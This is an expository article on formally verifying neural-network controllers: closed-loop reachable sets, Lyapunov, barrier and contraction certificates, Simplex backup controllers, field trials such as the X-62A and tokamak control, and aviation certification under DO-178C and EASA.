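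A refutation is easy to check because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. Accepting a claim that no counterexample exists requires trust in the whole verifier, unless the verifier also outputs a proof that a small, separate program can check. Some verifiers can already do this, and the organisers eventually want to require it. It seems reasonable to require it now for safety-critical controllers.

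### Stating the property for a camera image

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can specify in pixels which images contain a pedestrian, so researchers verify camera-based networks on sets of images that they can define.

The most common choice of set is a recorded image together with every image that differs from it by at most a fixed amount per pixel. A proof for this set shows that sensor noise or a deliberate attack within the limit can't change the network's answer. This addresses the critics' complaint about oversensitivity, but not the one about situations outside the training data. A road worker in a yellow jacket changes many pixels by far more than 2/255, and so does ordinary movement of the car. The network's answer for the recorded image must also be right. If the network mistakes a worker for a traffic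 cone in that image, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake for every image in the set.

Other sets describe physical changes. One group in the contest used a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel could vary as a camera moved. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and refuting 6. But the movements were tiny, such as 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees of rotation in either direction. Covering a metre of movement at that scale would take 50,000 proofs for each object. Covering every combination with one degree of rotation would take 100 million.

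For the taxiway problems, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and connected its output to the steering network. The combined network has only these four inputs, so engineers can state a property in terms of where the aircraft is instead of pixel values. The 60 problems checked whether the steering command stayed close to a simple linear formula, and nine tools solved all of them.

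These results cover only images that the generator can produce. To apply them to a real aircraft, engineers would have to show that the generator can reproduce, closely enough, every view the camera might record. They can test this on recordings, but the guarantee then depends on samples again. If the generator cannot produce an image of a vehicle parked across the taxiway, the proof does not cover how the controller would respond to one.

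## Proofs about the network and the machine together

A network can satisfy every property proved about it and still steer a machine into an accident. Suppose engineers have proved that a drone's collision-avoidance network always commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead. Once the drone has turned a few degrees, the other aircraft is no longer directly ahead, so the proof stops applying and the network could cancel the turn. Whether the two aircraft then miss each other depends on their speeds, how fast the drone turns and all the network's later commands.

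In closed-loop verification, the verifier receives the network's weights and equations for the machine the network controls, and tries to prove that the two together never reach an unsafe state.

### Collisions under the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks in closed loop. They made assumptions that favoured the networks, namely that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the drone follows each new piece of advice immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

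The method works backward from collisions.

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells of position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each piece of advice, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep the states where it would have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, which is where the system starts to operate.

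If no states remain for any cell, the system with rounded inputs is safe. Bak and Tran instead found paths from the starting distance to a collision. They made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounded inputs, also led to collisions. Katz and colleagues had earlier proved that many of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

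The result concerns an early prototype and doesn't include a collision rate. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe with a narrower range of drone speeds. Their method runs the network without analysing its layers, so it works for networks of any size. But the number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method can't be used with camera images.

### Reachable sets

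Most closed-loop verifiers work forward from a given set of starting states. They calculate the reachable set, meaning all the states the machine can get into within a given time, and check that it contains no unsafe state. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so verifiers calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period. Finding an unsafe state in the larger set doesn't prove the machine unsafe, because the machine may be unable to reach that state.

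Over-estimates can grow at every step. Take a simplified lane keeper whose command u moves the car halfway back to the middle of the lane, so that the offset d changes as follows:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = −0.5dₜ.

The car starts within 1 metre of the middle. A crude verifier bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this range to the range of d, and calculates that the car is within 1.5 metres of the middle after one step. That bound allows for a car 1 metre to the left being steered further left, which this controller never does. A better verifier tracks how the command depends on the offset. Suppose it can prove only that the command is within 0.1 metres of −0.5d.

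| Step | True range of offset | Separate ranges for d and u | Command tied to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 m | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m | ±0.6 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m | ±0.4 m |

After ten steps, the true offset is at most a millimetre, while the crude estimate allows more than 57 metres. The better estimate settles at 0.2 metres. Its range after one step lies inside the starting range, so the same calculation applies at every later step and the guarantee holds for all time.

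Boxes also become too large when the set of states rotates. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box about 1.4 times as wide, and turning that box by another 45 degrees requires a new box twice as wide as the original square, although the true set hasn't grown. Verifiers can reduce both errors by splitting the starting states into smaller pieces and following each one separately.

### Twelve test problems

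*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six tools on 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification software. Each problem has a plant, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance or reaching a goal. In four problems, simulated runs broke the requirement, which left eight to prove. The team's own tool, CLIPPER, certified six of the eight, and the next best, CORA, certified five.

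| Problem | State variables | Steps | Hidden layers × units | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Steadying a cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Driving a car to a goal | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865 s | 265 s |
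| Avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools settled the docking or quadrotor problem. Two of the tools couldn't attempt either, because they accept only ReLU networks.

CLIPPER combines the network and the plant's equations in a single calculation, so it keeps track of how commands depend on states across several steps. When its bounds are too loose, it can split the range of states at any step, not only at the start. It describes the reachable set with boxes, which probably explains why CORA was faster where the vehicle's heading turns.

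Network size doesn't explain which problems were hard. The two obstacle-avoidance networks have the same number of units, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 36 times as fast. Docking has only four state variables and a linear plant, but its proof would have to cover a set of starting positions about 30% as wide as the distance to the target. For the car, the figure is about 0.5%.

These proofs replace continuous movement with time steps of 0.05 to 1 second, so they don't cover what happens between steps. The step equations also only approximate the original plant.

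### Lyapunov and barrier functions

An engineer can sometimes avoid following the machine through time by finding a function that falls at every step. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If x* is the goal state and S a set of states around it, the conditions are

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ) for every xₜ in S,

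where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the machine also never leaves S, it approaches the goal from every starting state in S. For the simplified lane keeper, V = d² works, because halving the offset cuts V to a quarter. The verifier has to check only one step, but for every state in S.

A barrier function h proves that the machine avoids danger, whether or not it reaches a goal. In its simplest form, it must satisfy

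h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ 0 whenever h(xₜ) ≥ 0.

The machine starts where h isn't negative and can never cross to where it is. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is

h = distance − v²/(2b),

where v is the speed and b the strongest braking the car can manage. At 30 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 75 metres. A car 70 metres from the obstacle hasn't crashed yet, but h is already negative and no controller can save it. Full braking keeps h constant, so a controller is safe if it brakes fully whenever h reaches zero. A real controller needs a small margin because it acts only at intervals.

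### Training a controller together with its proof

Finding a Lyapunov function V for a network that is already trained is hard, so researchers often train the network and V together. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used a verifier during training. Whenever it found a state that violated the Lyapunov conditions, they used that counterexample to improve both the controller and V.

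Running a full verifier repeatedly during training is slow, so *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a quick search for states that break the conditions, and runs α,β-CROWN only afterwards to prove the result. Some of the conditions hold by design, because the formula for V always gives zero at the goal and a positive number elsewhere, and the controller always outputs the correct command at the goal. Training therefore only has to make V decrease and make the certified set S as large as possible.

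They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a chosen box B, then certified the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues require only that every state in B satisfy at least one of these:

- V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ is still in B
- V(xₜ) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the set they want to certify.

In the paper's two-variable example, each step shrinks the state by 10% and V is the squared distance from the goal. The older method certifies a circle that fills 79% of the square box, while the new one certifies the whole box. The difference would be much larger with more variables, since in 12 dimensions the corresponding ball fills only 0.03% of its box.

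Yang and colleagues believe they were the first to prove stability for networks that don't receive the full state. One controller balances a pendulum from its measured angle alone, using a motor with a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. A second network estimates the pendulum's speed. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. It allows for uncertainty only about the initial state, not for sensor noise or gusts of wind.

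### Guarantees with no time limit

Lyapunov and barrier functions provide guarantees with no time limit, but the verifier has to handle the plant and the network at once. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, VerSAILLE, that handles them separately. Engineers first use a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the machine safe forever. For the car, the rule might be to brake fully whenever h is close to zero. A network verifier then only has to prove that the network obeys the rule, which is a static property. Researchers have applied VerSAILLE to aircraft collision avoidance.

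Sirman and colleagues used the same division for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys. The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units, and its inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. If c is the concentration now, f(c) the dose and m the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration, the network must satisfy

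c + m × f(c) ≤ safe limit

for every c up to the limit. If the limit is 20, the concentration is 14 and each gram adds at most 5, the network may give at most 1.2 grams.

This rule about a single dose is enough for any number of doses. Earlier doses have passed their peak by the time the patient receives a new one, so the drug already in the blood can only decline. The new dose adds at most m × f(c), so the total stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The proof assistant Rocq checked this reasoning for patients in general, and the verifier Marabou checks the network using each patient's constants.

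The guarantee covers only overdoses in a simple model of the body, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients and didn't evaluate how well it treats infections. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof assistant accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

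### Contraction

Some controllers have to guide a machine along a route, such as a drone's route between buildings, instead of bringing it to rest at one point. For these, engineers can try to prove contraction, which means that any two paths the machine could take get closer together over time. If the planned route is one of these paths, a drone that starts off course will converge on it.

Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the state affect its rate of change under the controller, and let M be a matrix, possibly different at each state, that defines how to measure distance. The plant contracts at rate c if

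MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the movement and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The distance between two movements then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that they and the shortest path between them stay in the region where the condition holds.

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trained one network as the controller and another to produce M. He divided the states into boxes, starting with 256, and used interval bounds to check the condition on each. This worked for a pendulum with two state variables, over angles up to 160 degrees from upright.

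*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) extends the approach to a quadrotor with ten state variables. Checking every extreme combination of the entries in a ten-by-ten matrix would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, or more than 10³⁰. The paper uses a theorem that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for each region. Training the controller and proving the condition took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, and the certified region spans 20 metres in each direction.

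Their rate of 0.1 per second halves the distance, as measured by M, about every seven seconds. By their bounds, the ordinary distance could first grow about sevenfold. The proof also doesn't show that the quadrotor stays in the certified region, and it places no limit on the commands. Some simulated flights left the region and returned to the planned route, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will return. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave keeping the quadrotor in the region and limiting the commands to future work.

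### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network, but retraining may introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last command before a crash may not prevent the crash, because the car may already be going too fast to stop.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) start from a failed reachable-set calculation and search backward for an earlier decision that would have avoided the danger. Their controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command in each, so a repair can change the command in chosen cells without changing the others. Boiten's complaint that repairs to a network aren't local therefore doesn't apply to this type of controller.

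Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting a car ahead. Given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, their method took about 2 seconds on average and changed the command in 8% of cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures the verifier found took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97%. Given only the definition of a crash, the method still produced controllers with a proof of safety for all time, in about 19 seconds. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861, so the controllers didn't drive worse overall after the repair.

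Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for a docking task from the ARCH-COMP problems. They trained new controllers designed to be easier to verify, so this doesn't solve the docking problem that defeated the six tools. For the most unsafe of the three, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In another task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier couldn't prove it safe. Changing 39 cells made a proof possible. The test runs almost never entered some of the repaired areas, so the change may have removed a real but rare failure. Alternatively, the verifier's over-estimate may have made safe behaviour look dangerous. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 failure-free runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% per run.

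### How the cost of a proof grows

The number of state variables is usually the biggest obstacle, because of the curse of dimensionality. Smarter methods divide the range of states only where they need to, but the number of corner checks for contraction still doubles with each extra variable. Using a second network to estimate the state from sensors doubles the number of variables, as with Yang and colleagues' pendulum.

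Each extra time step adds another copy of the network and the machine to a reachable-set calculation, and over-estimates from early steps carry over into later ones. Lyapunov, barrier and contraction proofs avoid these problems because they check a condition at each state instead of following the machine through time, but it is difficult to find a suitable function for them.

Larger networks also take longer to verify, but the plant is often the greater obstacle. In the car problem, Akinwande and colleagues found that only 7 of the network's 500 units could have either sign in the initial calculation, so almost all of the looseness came from the car's equations.

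Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, measured the effects of network size and sensor inputs on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The controller uses LiDAR distance measurements to steer the car round a right-angled corner in a hallway. They tried to prove that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second run. To keep over-estimates small, they divided the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into pieces, usually 2 to 5 millimetres wide.

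| LiDAR rays | Hidden layers × units | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 × 64 | 1.7 hours |
| 21 | 2 × 128 | 5 hours |
| 41 | 2 × 64 | 3.3 hours, with 2 of 100 pieces unfinished |
| 61 | 2 × 64 | No proof |

The times for 21 rays are averages over the controllers that passed. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the total time. A small uncertainty in the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray will hit, and the verifier must then follow every possibility. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays, and the car's full scan has 1,081 rays.

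### Verified cars in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all 12 of their 21-ray controllers, ten of which had passed verification, on the real car. The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but it had reflective surfaces. When a laser pulse bounces off one of these at an angle, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. They ran each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with none covered.

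| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. Even with the surfaces covered, the controllers with a proof crashed about once every 70 seconds of driving. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults they couldn't eliminate. They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the two controllers without a proof did at least as well under those conditions.

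How easily a controller could be verified was a better guide to its behaviour in the unchanged hallway. The seven controllers that the tool could verify in 5-millimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for the three that needed 2-millimetre pieces. Controllers that react sharply to small changes are harder to verify, and may also cope worse with bad sensor readings. But six of the seven easier controllers came from the same training algorithm, which could also explain the difference.

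More than 90% of the LiDAR rays that weren't reflected away were within 5 centimetres of the model's predictions. When the team removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the controllers crashed in a pattern similar to the real crashes. However, the team couldn't train a controller to cope with these faults using the algorithms they had.

If a proof is valid, the real machine can fail only when one of the proof's assumptions is false. So to claim fewer than one failure per billion hours, engineers would need evidence that the assumptions are violated less often than that. Testing the assumptions directly would take the same 3 billion hours as testing the controller.

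Assumptions can still be easier to check than safety as a whole, because engineers can measure them separately and often. A car that takes 21 LiDAR readings ten times a second gives engineers 756,000 readings an hour to compare with the model. These readings aren't independent, though, and those from a hallway without mirrors can't test the model's predictions for mirrors.

Engineers can also relax the assumptions. If gusts push the simplified lane keeper by up to 10 centimetres at each step, the better estimate settles at 0.4 metres instead of 0.2, and the proof still works if the lane is wide enough. Such a proof also covers any modelling error whose effect is no larger than that of the assumed gusts. Most of the 12 problems in *Closing the Loop* allow for no disturbance.

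### Controllers that read camera images

Closed-loop proofs are much less advanced for controllers that use cameras. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency braking system that uses camera images and the car's speed, and must stop the car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. As in the taxiway problems, a second network generates the images. It generates each image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random inputs that change at every step.

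Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They simulated 5,000 runs from each cell to find crashes, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe. Their verifier could analyze the networks and car together over at most three control steps, or 0.15 seconds, at a time. After 374 hours of computation on graphics processors, 3,868 cells were still undecided.

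With CLIPPER and some simple physics, Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these cells, leaving 2,752. They settled some without analysing the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. The system has only two state variables, distance and speed, and one stationary obstacle, yet more than a quarter of the cells still have neither a proof nor a known crash.

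## Trials with backup controllers, and the certification rules

A proof made in advance has to cover every state the machine might reach. Instead of proving the network safe, engineers can check its commands while the machine runs and switch to a simpler controller when a safety limit is near. They call this run-time assurance. If it works, it undermines the critics' fifth premise, that no other part of the machine reliably catches a dangerous command in time.

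### How the backup takes over

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and argued that a simple, reliable component can protect a system whose main component is too complex to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it ran.

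A Simplex system has an advanced controller (here the network), a backup controller and a monitor. At each step:

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the plant could be in by the next check if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could keep the plant safe from all of those states.
4. If it could, the plant obeys the network. If not, the backup takes over.

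The backup's recovery region is the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. The monitor has to switch before the plant leaves this region, which may be well before any danger is visible. The car in the barrier-function example needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car might cover another 3 metres and reach 30.3 metres per second, from which it needs 76.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch with about 80 metres left.

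This calculation uses the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and the grip of the road, but not the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. On ice that allows braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 450 metres, and a monitor set for dry tarmac would switch far too late.

Airliners already use a version of this arrangement without neural networks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that is based on the 747's control laws and keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

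A cautious monitor makes the machine less useful because it takes control away from the network in many situations the network would have handled. Engineers can reduce these unnecessary takeovers by calculating the reachable set during operation, from the machine's actual state, instead of using a fixed worst-case rule. Xiang and colleagues describe a method that does this in tens of milliseconds and lets the advanced controller operate in a larger region.

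In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it never hands control back. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the network and used these takeovers to retrain it during operation. They applied the method to a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. Other designs avoid a sudden switch by gradually adjusting the network's command as the plant approaches the safety limit, usually with a barrier function.

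### Backups that nobody has verified

Simplex normally requires a proof that the backup is safe throughout its recovery region, which can be hard to obtain for a complicated plant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. Before the network's command reaches the plant, the backup must supply a complete plan for keeping the plant safe afterwards, and the monitor checks that plan. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and lets the command through; otherwise, the plant follows the last plan that passed.

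The backup can then be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 fighters. The controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands, but Mehmood and colleagues proved that the aircraft could not collide. The proof assumes that the model the monitor uses to check each plan is accurate. If a real F-16 turned more slowly than in the model, a plan could pass the check and still end in a collision.

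### Multiplying two failure rates

Run-time assurance is appealing because two modest failure rates can multiply to give a very low one. Suppose the network gives an unsafe command once every 10,000 hours, and the guard (the monitor and backup together) fails to deal with one such command in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the machine fails at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

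or once in a billion hours, which matches aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

Engineers could test both figures. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 hours without an unsafe command would support the network's rate, and 100 machines could run those hours in less than two weeks. The guard would have to handle 300,000 staged unsafe commands without a failure, which is practical in simulation. Testing the whole machine directly would take 3 billion hours.

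The result depends heavily on independence. Let λ be the rate of unsafe commands, q the guard's failure probability when it works from good information, and β the share of unsafe commands that have a cause which also disables the guard. The machine's failure rate is then

λ[β + (1 − β)q].

| Share of unsafe commands with a shared cause | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
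| 1 in 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If 1% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also makes the guard fail, the machine is a thousand times less safe than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Improving the guard hardly helps, because it cannot act in those cases.

A shared sensor is one example. In the hallway where Ivanov and colleagues tested their small racing car, reflective surfaces made the LiDAR show open space where there was a wall. An emergency braking monitor that used the same LiDAR would have received the same false reading and failed to brake. Engineers could inject 300,000 bad steering commands in staged tests and still miss this flaw if they always gave the monitor correct distances.

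A second copy of the sensor or network can fail at the same time as the first, as voting programs do, so adding one doesn't solve the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the number of shared failures. A radar would probably detect a wall that a laser missed, but heavy rain, a mud-covered bumper or an error in a shared map could still affect both. Engineers can't easily show by testing that such causes are rare enough, so they have to argue from the physics of the sensors and the wiring of the machine.

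### Machines with a safe fallback

According to the aerospace research group AVSI, it is an open question when a Simplex architecture cannot work. It can't work if the backup has no safe action to take when the monitor detects danger. Many industrial machines do have a safe action. A warehouse robot can stop, and a plant operator can switch a cooling tower back to its old controller.

Stopping an insulin pump prevents a further overdose, but a patient who depends on it needs insulin again within hours. A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard.

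An aircraft can't stop in the air, but it may still have a safe manoeuvre. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a predefined roll and pull. This works because the danger is below and the air above is usually clear, but the same manoeuvre could cause a collision in a tight formation. A rocket landing on its engines has fewer options in its last seconds, since it may not have enough fuel to climb away and try again.

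The backup controller can be much simpler than the network because it doesn't have to do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A network that drives through city traffic may need millions of parameters, while a controller that only brakes needs very few. But if stopping safely requires the car to find a gap in traffic and pull over, the backup needs much of the perception that engineers didn't trust the network to provide.

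False alarms carry a risk too. Suppose a monitor needlessly stops a car on a motorway once every 100 hours, and one in a million of these stops leads to a fatal crash. The monitor would then cause a fatal crash every 100 million hours, ten times the rate in the aviation example, even if the network never made a mistake.

### Neural network controllers in field trials

Research teams have used neural networks to control several fast, unstable machines. The safeguards varied widely, partly because a failure would have been more serious on some machines than on others.

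| Trial | What the network controlled | What guarded it | Likely cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A fighter, 2022–2023 | Combat manoeuvres | Pilots on board, and automatic limits that returned the aircraft to its normal controls | Loss of aircraft and crew |
| TCV fusion device, 2022 | Voltages of magnetic coils | Very short runs and electrical limits | A lost plasma |
| DIII-D fusion device, 2024 | Targets for heating and plasma shape | Conventional controllers that carried out the targets | A lost plasma and stress on the device |
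| Drone race, 2023 | Thrust and turning rates | A closed course | A broken drone |
| Drone race, 2025 | Motor commands | A closed course | A broken drone |

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers trained neural networks by reinforcement learning in simulation and then let them fly the aircraft. The programme included 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the final tests, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

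DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is impressive evidence that a network can control a high-performance aircraft in difficult manoeuvres, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 21 flights had gone without a takeover, the 3/p rule would only justify claiming a rate below one takeover in seven flights. The software also changed during the trials, so the flights didn't all test the same controller.

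Tokamaks are fusion devices that use magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, away from their walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in simulation to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The network then adjusted the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes, typically following the planned boundary to within about a centimetre. In one experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

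*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a network given a higher-level task at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Tearing instabilities disturb the magnetic field and can make the plasma collapse. A second network predicted how likely an instability was, and the controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high while avoiding instabilities. In the reported experiment, the controller kept the plasma stable where a comparable run with conventional settings had failed. Both tokamaks can tolerate a sudden collapse of the plasma, but in a much larger reactor it could damage the walls.

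Drone races give a better idea of how often a network fails, because the teams pushed their controllers to the limit and counted the crashes. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their controller, Swift, against three human champions on a course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about 17.5 seconds for three laps. Of its ten losses, four came after it hit a gate and four after it collided with the other drone.

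Swift's 25 races, at about 17.5 seconds each, amount to little more than seven minutes of flying, so it collided roughly once a minute. The rate would be much lower if it flew slowly and alone. Racing rewards a controller for taking risks that a passenger aircraft would avoid. Swift had also learned to fly in one setting, and its vision system needed the surroundings to look much as they did in the training data.

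In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. Its network sent commands directly to the motors, without the conventional low-level controller that Swift had used.

These trials show that networks can control real machines with very fast dynamics, even after training mostly in simulation. The published results mainly measure performance, so they can't provide the values of q and β needed for a safety calculation.

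### Why the aviation software standard fits networks badly

Regulators assign aircraft software a development assurance level, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. They don't normally assign it a failure rate, because software faults are design errors and don't appear at random as a broken wire does. Developers must provide more evidence for higher levels. The main software standard, DO-178C, is built around written requirements. Developers break each requirement into smaller ones until they are detailed enough to code, then trace every piece of code back to a requirement and test it.

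At level C, tests must also execute every statement in the program, and levels A and B add stricter coverage conditions. If some code never runs during tests based on the requirements, the developers may have left out a requirement or added code that no requirement calls for.

Code coverage is almost useless as a measure of how well a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a lane-keeping network is a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for every layer, so processing a single camera image can execute all of it. If an engineer reversed the signs of the last layer's weights, the car would steer the wrong way, but the same test would still achieve full coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, agree with Boiten that measuring coverage of the neurons instead doesn't help, since one test case can cover them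 all.

Traceability has a similar problem, because no individual weight has an assigned function. In 2023 slides, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace called the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks. Coverage measurements can't reveal missing training data either. A developer could formally satisfy these parts of DO-178C and still know very little about how the network behaves.

Developers usually train a network with software and hardware that they can't install in an aircraft, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies, so evidence about the trained network doesn't automatically apply to the installed one.

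### What European regulators ask for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide what it calls learning assurance. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, defines this as systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. In practice, the developer must

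- define the operating domain, and show that the data are correct and represent it
- test the network on independent data, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it could perform on unseen data
- show that small disturbances don't cause large errors
- show that the network still behaves as it did in training after installation on the aircraft
- record data in service, so that investigators can study failures.

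The operating domain partly replaces the missing link between code and requirements. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's newer draft, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer may be unable to trace an output to a rule, but can show that it occurred under conditions for which there is evidence about the network. This works only if the domain's description covers everything that matters. For example, a description limited to altitude, light and weather would not show whether the training data included a vehicle parked across the runway.

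EASA will also initially restrict networks trained by supervised learning (from examples with known answers) to the less critical levels, C and D, because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the hardest objectives at A and B. A developer can't obtain a lower level for the network by pointing to other safeguards within the same machine-learning component. This makes the run-time arithmetic less useful in practice, at least for guards built into the component.

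A second scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can act, but a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it has full authority. A network that flew an aircraft with no pilot able to intervene would be at Level 3.

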